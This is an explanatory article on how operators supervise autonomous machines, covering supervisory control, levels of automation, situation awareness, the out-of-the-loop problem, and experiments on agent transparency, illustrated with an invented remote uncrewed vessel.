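# How Autonomous Machines Can Keep Their Operators Aware and Let Them Intervene

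## What it means to supervise an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine chooses its own actions over some period without a human command for each one. Ships, aircraft, cars, spacecraft and weapons can all work this way to some degree, and somebody nearly always remains responsible for what they do. *From knowledge science to symbiosis science* (Bradshaw, 2013) observed that people had important roles in virtually every significant deployment up to then, including military drones, NASA's rovers and the underwater robots that respond to oil spills. Those people and the machine's designers have to work out how a person who gives few orders can still notice trouble and respond usefully.

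Suppose a watchstander, the person on duty in an operations room, is ashore supervising an uncrewed vessel three hundred miles away. The vessel has a route, a range of speeds and rules for avoiding traffic, and it steers itself. The watchstander is its operator, the person responsible for supervising a machine while it runs, whether aboard, nearby or, as here, remote. For most of the night she only watches a chart, some camera feeds and a list of alerts. Now and then she tells the vessel to slow down, refuses a course change, or takes the helm herself over a satellite link. Each of these is an intervention, meaning any operator act that changes what the machine is doing, from a small correction to an emergency stop. Taking the helm is also a handover, because control passes from machine to human. Transferring control to a colleague at another station when her shift ends is a handover too.

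Her job gets harder if the vessel has more than one mode, a setting that determines how the machine behaves and responds to commands. It may have one mode for harbours and another for open water, and "hold position" might idle the engines in one and run them against the current in the other. Whether she can tell which mode is active depends on the vessel's transparency, which is how much she can see of its state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. If her employer gives her four vessels instead of one, her fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can supervise effectively, also matters.

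Even a vessel that can steer itself needs a watchstander, and James Gunderson and Cheryl Martin explained why in their preface to a 2004 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Designers can ignore change if a machine has one brief task. Over a long deployment, though, equipment degrades, the weather shifts, the machine meets obstacles nobody prepared it for, and the people who sent it may change their minds about what they want it to do.

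### Supervisory control

The watchstander's work is an example of supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and stepping in when needed. Much of the early thinking about supervisory control concerned the sea. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, especially semi-autonomous systems under human supervision. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research on the subject, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory.

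For undersea work, engineers compromised by adding a modest computer to the remote arm and keeping a person for planning and judgement. Divers were near their depth limits, and a person moving the arm by hand had to cope with murky water, clumsy grippers and signal delays. Nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone.

In a system that T. L. Brooks developed at MIT in the late 1970s, the operator mostly gave a robot arm instructions and watched it carry them out, instead of moving it directly. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, then entered a grasp, a half turn and a small outward pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free, and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator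 could also take over at any point by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

In a later text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan divided supervision into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. For the watchstander, this means choosing a route, entering it, watching the vessel follow it, working out why the vessel has slowed down, perhaps overriding it, and writing better instructions for next time. Sheridan thought it was still difficult to say what the proper human role is in each context, and he doubted that any single model could cover all six functions.

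Monitoring fills most of an operator's shift, while diagnosis and intervention are rare and must be done quickly. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### In the loop and on the loop

The watchstander is in the loop if the vessel proposes a course change and waits for her approval, and on the loop if it makes the change unless she stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the same terms to explain US policy on autonomous weapons and adds a third case. The human is out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further operator action.

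Under the military definitions, a human who is in the loop for one decision may have no chance to intervene afterwards. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a human as in the loop when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile can meet that definition even if the operator cannot call it back after launch. A single run can also combine different forms of supervision. The same directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set time and area to either break off or get more operator input before continuing.

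People use these labels loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while an update of the directive was pending, says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" systems. It is safer to ask, for each decision, what happens if the operator stays silent than to rely on the labels.

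### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report contains a ten-level scale that helps with this. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
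| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The step from 5 to 6 is the one to watch. At level 5 the watchstander's silence blocks the course change, and at level 6 her silence lets it through. If she has gone to get coffee, she causes a delay under the first design and gives her consent under the second. (The delay is not always the safer outcome, since a vessel that waits for approval may run into the thing it proposed to avoid.)

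A single number can still be misleading, because a machine does several different things on the way to an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The watchstander's vessel might aim its own cameras and radar and calculate by itself how close another ship will pass, which would be high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing. It might then need her approval for any large change of course, which is level 5 for deciding, and move the rudder without help once she agrees. Calling the whole vessel "level 5" would hide most of these differences. The three researchers were also more cautious about automating decisions than information gathering, at least where a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

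Bradshaw objected to using levels of autonomy at all. He argued that such schemes assign tasks to a machine according to what it can do unaided, usually without regard to context. Decades of research on human teams had found that success depends largely on how people manage the dependencies between their tasks. He reported that a 2012 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended replacing "levels of autonomy" with a framework centred on collaboration between humans and computers.

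This complaint seems right about design, because an engineer can't tell from "Level 6" how long the veto window should be or what the watchstander must see to use it. The scale works better as a description, because it specifies who acts when nobody gives an instruction, and any account of collaboration must specify that too.

### Situation awareness

The watchstander needs situation awareness to use a veto well. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

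Level 1 is perception. The watchstander sees a new radar contact two miles off the vessel's starboard bow. Level 2 is understanding what the contact means for her goals. She recognises that it is a trawler with its nets out, so it cannot easily get out of the way. Level 3 is projection. She works out that the trawler will cross the vessel's track in eight minutes, and that the avoidance rules will then turn the vessel towards a shoal.

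An operator can fail at any of these levels. She may miss the contact, mistake it for a yacht, or identify it correctly but not foresee the machine's turn towards the shoal. The last failure is peculiar to supervision, because someone steering by hand knows which way she intends to turn, while a supervisor has to predict what the machine will do as well as what will happen at sea.

### The time budget

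All of this takes time, and the machine keeps moving meanwhile. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention still helps. An operator can intervene successfully only if

$$T_{\text{available}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{machine}}$$

where the last term is the machine's response time, from the operator's command to the moment the machine starts to behave differently.

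The numbers in this example are invented. The vessel and a fishing boat are closing at 10 metres per second. Radar first detects the boat at 1,800 metres, 180 seconds before a collision. The vessel needs 60 seconds to get clear once its rudder moves, so the time budget, from the first radar return to the rudder moving, is 120 seconds. The watchstander takes 30 seconds to notice the boat, 25 to understand the danger, 15 to decide and 10 to enter a new course. The satellite link and the vessel's own checks take another 20, so the total is 100 seconds and she has 20 to spare.

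If she also has a second vessel to look after and notices the boat only after 60 seconds, her total response time rises to 130 seconds, which is too slow even though she does everything else as fast as before. An alarm that cut the time she takes to notice to 5 seconds would reduce the total to 75. Slowing the vessel would give her more time to respond. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the same radar range leaves 225 seconds before a collision. If the turn still takes 60 seconds, she has 165 seconds to respond, which is more than the 130 she needs when distracted.

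Operators take longer on some occasions than on others. If their average total time barely fits within the time available, they will often be late, so a designer should check the inequality using a slow response to a confusing event at four in the morning.

In some settings, one delay alone is long enough to make waiting for an operator impractical. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft with humans out of the loop because, as Bradshaw explains, waiting for signals to travel to Earth and back would have impaired the craft's response to urgent problems and its use of unexpected chances for science. Operator skill can't shorten that delay. In the invented case at sea, the person accounts for 80 of the 100 seconds, so there is much more to gain from helping her notice and understand.

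### The 2019 symposium

The AAAI symposium *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Machines, and Human Awareness: User Interventions, Intuition and Mutually Constructed Context*, held at Stanford University on 25–27 March 2019, examined how a machine might give that help and what help it needs in return. W. F. Lawless of Paine College in Georgia chaired the organising committee, with Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge of the US Naval Research Laboratory as co-organisers. In their call for papers, which AAAI published, they complained that machine learning could not explain the contexts in which it operated, and that self-driving vehicles, already involved in fatal crashes, often relied on sparse data.

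They first asked whether user interventions can give a machine better context in unfamiliar environments or during unexpected events. For example, the watchstander might tell the vessel about a sailing race that is missing from its data. The idea dates back to at least 2002, when Robert Hoffman summarised the findings of the researcher David Woods in a list that Bradshaw reprints. According to the list, machines need people to keep them aligned to context, and people build machines partly to keep themselves informed of events.

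The organisers also wanted to know how machines can explain contexts and decisions to humans who rely on intuition, which means judging quickly by recognising a pattern rather than deliberately comparing options. An experienced watchstander may sense that a contact is behaving oddly before she can say why, and a long table of probabilities may not help her much at that moment.

Their remaining question was whether a human and a machine can construct context jointly, building and repairing an account of the situation by exchanging the information each has. This mutually constructed context is closely related to common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners in a task share and know that they share.

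The second question changed after the meeting. In the call, it concerned explaining decisions *to* humans relying on intuition, but in the chairs' account, Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series*, it concerns decisions *by* those humans. This may be a slip, but the two versions pose different problems. The call's version requires the machine to explain itself, while the later one requires it to make sense of a person who may be unable to say why she acted. The chairs' example of a machine that failed as a teammate was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 without having alerted its driver.

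The call doesn't define "context" or propose a way to measure whether a human and a machine share it, so its questions are better read as an agenda than as hypotheses. Some are speculative, such as whether machines would share context with humans if they developed subjective states. Others are practical. For example, participants in a joint session with a symposium on privacy discussed whether what teammates tell each other should stay within the team unless someone has broken a rule or law.

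The organisers had planned a book from the start. *Human-Machine Shared Contexts* (Lawless, Mittu and Sofge, 2020) returns to the first wording of the questions. Its twenty chapters cover subjects as different as virtual health care and how robots should communicate with people when the robots fail. The contributors also debate whether machines should communicate only with each other, only with humans, or with both.

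## Why operators lose track of the machine

When an automated system fails, the person supervising it often struggles to take over, even if people used to do the job by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. "Out of the loop" means something different here than in weapons policy. A watchstander may approve every turn her vessel makes and still have little idea what is around it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates a control loop from an information loop, and she has dropped out of the information loop.

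Endsley and Kiris studied the problem in 1995 with a navigation task. People made decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends what to do, and then the program failed. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives and will remember something about them, but they can accept a recommended route without making that comparison.

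They also named other possible causes, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and lost skill. These call for different remedies. Regular practice at the helm would help a watchstander who has forgotten how to steer, but it wouldn't help her notice a radar contact at four in the morning.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how operators, mainly in industrial plants, end up in this position. A designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator gets the jobs the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Usually she has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Both jobs require skills and knowledge that people acquire by running the process themselves, which she no longer does.

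Monitoring is also difficult because the operator has to check decisions that the computer was installed to make better than a person can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't redo the computer's calculations in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is a poor standard for checking them.

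That argument goes a little too far, since checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. The watchstander can see that the vessel's course crosses a shoal without having to plot a better one. The argument is strongest where no simple check exists, for example when the computer is balancing dozens of variables and a good decision looks as odd as a bad one.

### Declining vigilance

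Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens, citing experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950. Researchers have since seen vigilance decline in people who monitor semi-automated trains, oversee industrial processes or watch computer networks for intruders.

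The obvious ways to keep an operator attentive are less effective than they seem. A supervisor can make the operator write down readings every few minutes, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Adding artificial failures would give the operator more to detect, but it would also teach her not to trust the system.

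Automation can also hide a problem from an operator who is paying attention. Suppose a vessel's port engine is slowly losing power, and the autopilot keeps the vessel straight by adding a little rudder every hour. The track on the chart looks normal until the rudder reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor what they control for unusual movements, and to fail obviously. Graceful degradation, though a virtue in a human worker, makes a machine's failure harder to spot.

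### Complacency towards a reliable system

A complacent operator checks a system less than she should because it has been working well. She can be complacent without being bored or tired, even while working hard on something else.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this on 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and the computer normally detected and corrected them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

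For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Both groups caught similar shares of the faults the computer missed in the first block, but the variable-reliability group did significantly better in all eleven blocks that followed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the experimenters turned off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

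Within that group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven. This is surprising, because one would expect people to watch a machine closely if it missed nearly half the faults. The researchers' explanation was that people form an opinion of a consistent machine early and then stop revising it. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Real autopilots are also far more reliable than the computer in the experiment. The researchers suspected that complacency would still be a problem at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this.

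In a journal article the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. They also found that when people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So people could see the failures, but the competing work drew their attention away.

This need not conflict with the half-hour limit on vigilance, because gauges that go wrong more than once a minute give an operator much more to respond to than a quiet night at sea. Together, the two findings make it hard for an employer to decide whether to give the watchstander other work. If she has paperwork to do, she will probably neglect a vessel that has been running well, and if she has nothing else to do, she will struggle to stay attentive.

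### Loss of skill

Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Manual skills fade with disuse, especially the ability to judge the timing and size of adjustments. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when she takes over. She will also be taking over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. If the process then responds strangely, she can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or she misjudged an adjustment.

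Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

An operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The watchstander in the earlier example has 120 seconds. If she has not been following events, she will have to act on whatever she can gather in a fraction of that time.

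Short periods of automation seem to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control, repeating the cycle four times. They found no significant loss of performance after the return. But ten minutes is far too short to show the effects of years of disuse, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce.

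Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. At one automated plant, operators were so keen to switch to manual that managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them. The need for practice grows as automation improves, because operators who rarely have to intervene get almost no experience of doing so.

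### Confusion about the current mode

An alert, suspicious and skilled operator can still be wrong about what the machine is set to do. In mode confusion, she believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Her commands then have effects she did not intend, and she wrongly predicts what the machine will do next.

Endsley lists the crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, for instance, a 3.3-degree path loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

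Mode errors are hard to catch because the command is correct for the mode the operator has in mind. Checking the number again may only reassure her. She needs to check the mode, but she has no reason to if she thinks she already knows it. The risk increases if the machine can change mode by itself, as the watchstander's vessel might when it crosses a harbour boundary. The destroyer USS John S. McCain's collision in 2017 followed a related confusion over which station controlled what.

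### How researchers measure awareness

To test whether lost awareness explains poor performance, researchers need a way to measure awareness. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, an experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions. The experimenter might ask a watchstander where the nearest contact is, whether it is free to manoeuvre and whether it will cross her vessel's track in the next ten minutes. These questions cover perception, understanding and projection. The experimenter can check the answers against the simulator's records, but cannot use the technique on a real ship because there is no way to pause it.

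In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions without freezing the task or hiding the displays, and records how quickly the operator answers. An operator can therefore score well by remembering information or by knowing where to find it. But answering the questions adds to the operator's work, and a slow answer may only mean that she was busy.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves. In its short form, they rate the demands on their attention ($D$), the attention they had available ($S$) and their understanding of the situation ($U$), and the score is

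$$\text{SA} = U - (D - S)$$

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is cheap and requires no simulator. But people can't take account of what they failed to notice, so a watchstander who never saw a trawler may give herself a high score.

A machine that could measure an operator's awareness from her body would not need to ask her questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; Tristan Endsley, not Mica) tested this idea with 31 people aged 20 to 38. They ran a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes while wearing sensors for brain electrical activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. The researchers then tried to predict the scores from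 the sensor data.

They measured accuracy with $Q^2$, which compares a model's errors on data withheld from it with the errors from guessing the average score every time:

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is an actual score, $\hat{y}$ the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. The basic models achieved 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised the total to 0.41, and a version using only brain electrical activity and eye movements reached 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the sensor data, none of 50 repetitions did as well as the real models.

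The signals therefore contain some information about awareness, but not yet enough to rely on. The basic model's typical error for the total was about 0.6 standard deviations, and Smith and colleagues accept that their predictions may not be useful for real-time intervention. Data from every participant appeared in every part of the test, so nobody knows how well the models would work on a new person. The awareness scores were averages over three neighbouring trials, so some of the withheld scores probably overlapped with scores used to build the models, which could make the predictions look better than they are. Most participants were not trained for such work, and the brain sensors take time to fit and are sensitive to movement.

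### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If automation causes operators to lose track of the machine, more automation might do more damage. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the hope that intermediate levels of automation would avoid this by keeping operators involved. Others expected a trade-off at every level, which they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. More automation would improve performance and reduce workload while everything worked, but make matters worse when the automation failed.

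Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this idea on the basis of a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Each experiment compared at least two designs, and the meta-analysis ranked these from least to most automated. A design counted as more automated if it had a higher level of automation or if it automated a later function, such as deciding as well as analysing. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with a ranking by results. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

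$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of designs, $C$ the number of pairs in which the more automated design scored higher and $D$ the number in which it scored lower. Tau is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies), −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down (nine studies) and −0.29 for situation awareness (eleven studies). These figures show the direction of the effects but not their size, so a designer can't use −0.34 to predict how many seconds an operator will lose. Results also varied between studies. Of the eleven studies of awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

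The pattern was much stronger in six studies that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is based on very little data, because some of the six studies did not measure recovery from a breakdown. It does fit Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who choose actions themselves have a reason to keep thinking about the situation.

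Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the predicted trade-offs applied to professionals doing realistic work. Licensed operating crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it was predicted to fall, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

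In their reply, Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators, since the participants in 14 of the 18 were students. But they argued that the nuclear experiment had tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computerised system that helped crews work through procedures, kept working. Such a system might well make a broken valve easier to deal with, but that doesn't show what happens when the software itself gives bad advice.

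They also objected to the measure of awareness, which assessed whether operators knew how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

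The objection about the valve seems to rule out treating this experiment as a refutation. But it doesn't show that the lumberjack effect holds for professionals. That would take experiments in which experts' own automation fails, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question remains open. A designer can reasonably expect some loss when a machine starts choosing actions for people, but has no good basis for predicting how large the loss will be for a trained crew.

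### Supervising systems that learn

The automation in Parasuraman's experiments followed a script that set when it would fail. Systems that learn their behaviour from data are harder to supervise, because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which they will go wrong. Their reliability may also fall without warning. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation, and point out that operators have to infer it from a few partly random errors while working.

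Even an operator who catches every error will struggle to tell from a short run of decisions whether a machine has become less reliable. Suppose a system normally makes one error in 100 decisions, and a change in the weather raises this to five in 100. Over the next 20 decisions, the degraded system still has a 36% chance of making no errors ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). If its error rate hadn't changed, it would have an 18% chance of making at least one ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$). The operator therefore can't conclude much from either a clean run or a single mistake.

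More people now supervise learned systems while driving than in any other setting, but the evidence on their attention is inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found problematic levels of mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road are also mixed.

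Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, asked how drivers predict what such a car will do. They interviewed 16 owners of cars with driver-assistance systems, 12 of them Teslas, and found that the drivers had made up their own theories. One had seen the car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and put the difference down to size. Another thought it avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. One driver believed that the system became overwhelmed on crowded streets, while another thought that it stopped working on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little to go on. (They drove different makes of car, so both could be right.)

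Drivers acted on these theories, for example by switching the system off in tourist areas. The interviews can't show whether this made them quicker to catch a mistake, and 16 volunteers are not a representative sample. But predicting what the machine will do is part of situation awareness, and these drivers were guessing, with little information to check their guesses against.

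## What the machine should show about itself

Drivers would have to guess less if their cars showed what they had detected and were about to do. Such displays let the operator see into the machine, which is one meaning of "transparency". Engineers who build remote controls use the word for nearly the opposite aim, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. These engineers call a robot arm transparent when it seems to vanish and the operator feels that she is handling the object herself. A supervisor isn't handling anything, so she needs the machine to be easy to notice.

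### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out the best-known scheme for deciding what to show. An "agent" can be a program or a robot. Level 1 of the scheme covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

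Suppose the watchstander's vessel is heading north at 10 knots when it detects a coaster (a small cargo ship) four miles off its starboard bow. (The numbers are again invented.) The vessel turns 30 degrees to starboard. A level 1 display shows the new heading and marks the coaster as the contact the vessel is avoiding.

Level 2 adds that the two ships would otherwise pass within a quarter of a mile in 17 minutes. The coaster is crossing from starboard, so the collision regulations require the vessel to give way, and turning to port would take it across the coaster's bow.

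Level 3 adds a prediction that the vessel will pass about a mile behind the coaster in 13 minutes. It also shows that this prediction is based on less than a minute of radar tracking and assumes that the coaster will hold its course. If the watchstander has just heard on the radio that the coaster is about to turn and pick up a harbour pilot, she can see that the news contradicts this assumption and intervene.

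The levels mirror Endsley's perception, understanding and projection, but they describe what a display shows. A person has to perceive a contact before understanding it, but a display can show the prediction without the reasons. Chen and colleagues suggested doing this for urgent decisions, when the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the field for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

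Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always increase trust, since an operator who sees on the display that the machine is often wrong should trust it less. They wanted operators to accept the machine's good decisions and override its bad ones, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). ("UxV" means any uncrewed vehicle.) College students directed a mixed group of vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. The students completed eight missions at each level. In three of every eight, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

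The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and their ability to search the area. The fullest also showed predictions and their uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the size of the improvement at each step, so one can calculate the results for the basic display. The table's last column combines the five missions in which plan A was right with the three in which it was wrong.

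| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Accepting plan A every time would have been correct in 62.5% of missions, and the students who saw only the plans did little better. Seeing reasons helped students both accept plan A when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The last step helped them reject plan A when it was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Neither their workload nor their response time increased.

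In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a redesigned display. Participants again performed better with more information and did not report significantly more workload, but this time they took longer to respond. In an earlier test of the interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance rose but usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty. A designer who only asks operators which display they like best may therefore choose one that they perform worse with.

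In Mercado's experiment, the information behind each recommendation was always accurate. The students had to notice when a correctly described plan did not fit their orders. Operators do face this problem, since the watchstander often has information that the vessel lacks, but it is easier than catching the machine's own mistake in an explanation.

### Where more information helps

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments published between 2000 and early 2021, about half of them military. Nine measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect, sometimes both in different tests. Only two found that transparency increased mental workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase was mainly in "physical" workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

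This is encouraging, but 12 of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and one had only ten participants. In another experiment, awareness improved when measured by SAGAT's questions but not by SART's self-ratings.

The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When its display showed predictions as well as its current state and reasons, people gave better answers about why it was acting as it was and what would happen next. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their answers further. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), people supervised a robot moving through simulated city streets, and fuller displays did not improve their awareness.

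One extra fact can undo the benefit of an explanation. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with help from RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. People were less complacent and chose better routes when RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. When it also reported that the information was an hour old, complacency returned to about its original level. The age of a fog report is hard to use because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route. Reasons then helped little, and they seemed to make matters worse for people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

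Professionals don't always benefit either. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The first two made the activity of local automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, easier to see. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, this reduced the crews' workload and helped them respond faster. In the third, software ran procedures for the whole plant and had its own displays. The displays brought no clear benefit, and crews using them detected fewer process deviations.

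The type of automation changed between the experiments, so it's unclear what made the difference. But where the information appeared may be part of the explanation. In the earlier experiments, some of it appeared next to the equipment on displays the crews already used, while the later displays gave crews one more place to look. This is a reason to draw the vessel's intended track on the watchstander's chart instead of in a separate window.

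### Navigators supervising collision avoidance

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the watchstander's job. Thirty-four ship navigators interpreted the output of an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They saw sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

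The display came out of van de Merwe's doctoral research, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when they avoid collisions themselves, then developed the design in workshops with five. This order makes sense because a navigator can only check a machine's reasoning if it uses the quantities she would use herself.

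Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect on understanding, the second of Endsley's levels. The navigators therefore understood the system's reasoning even in heavy traffic, when they would most need to.

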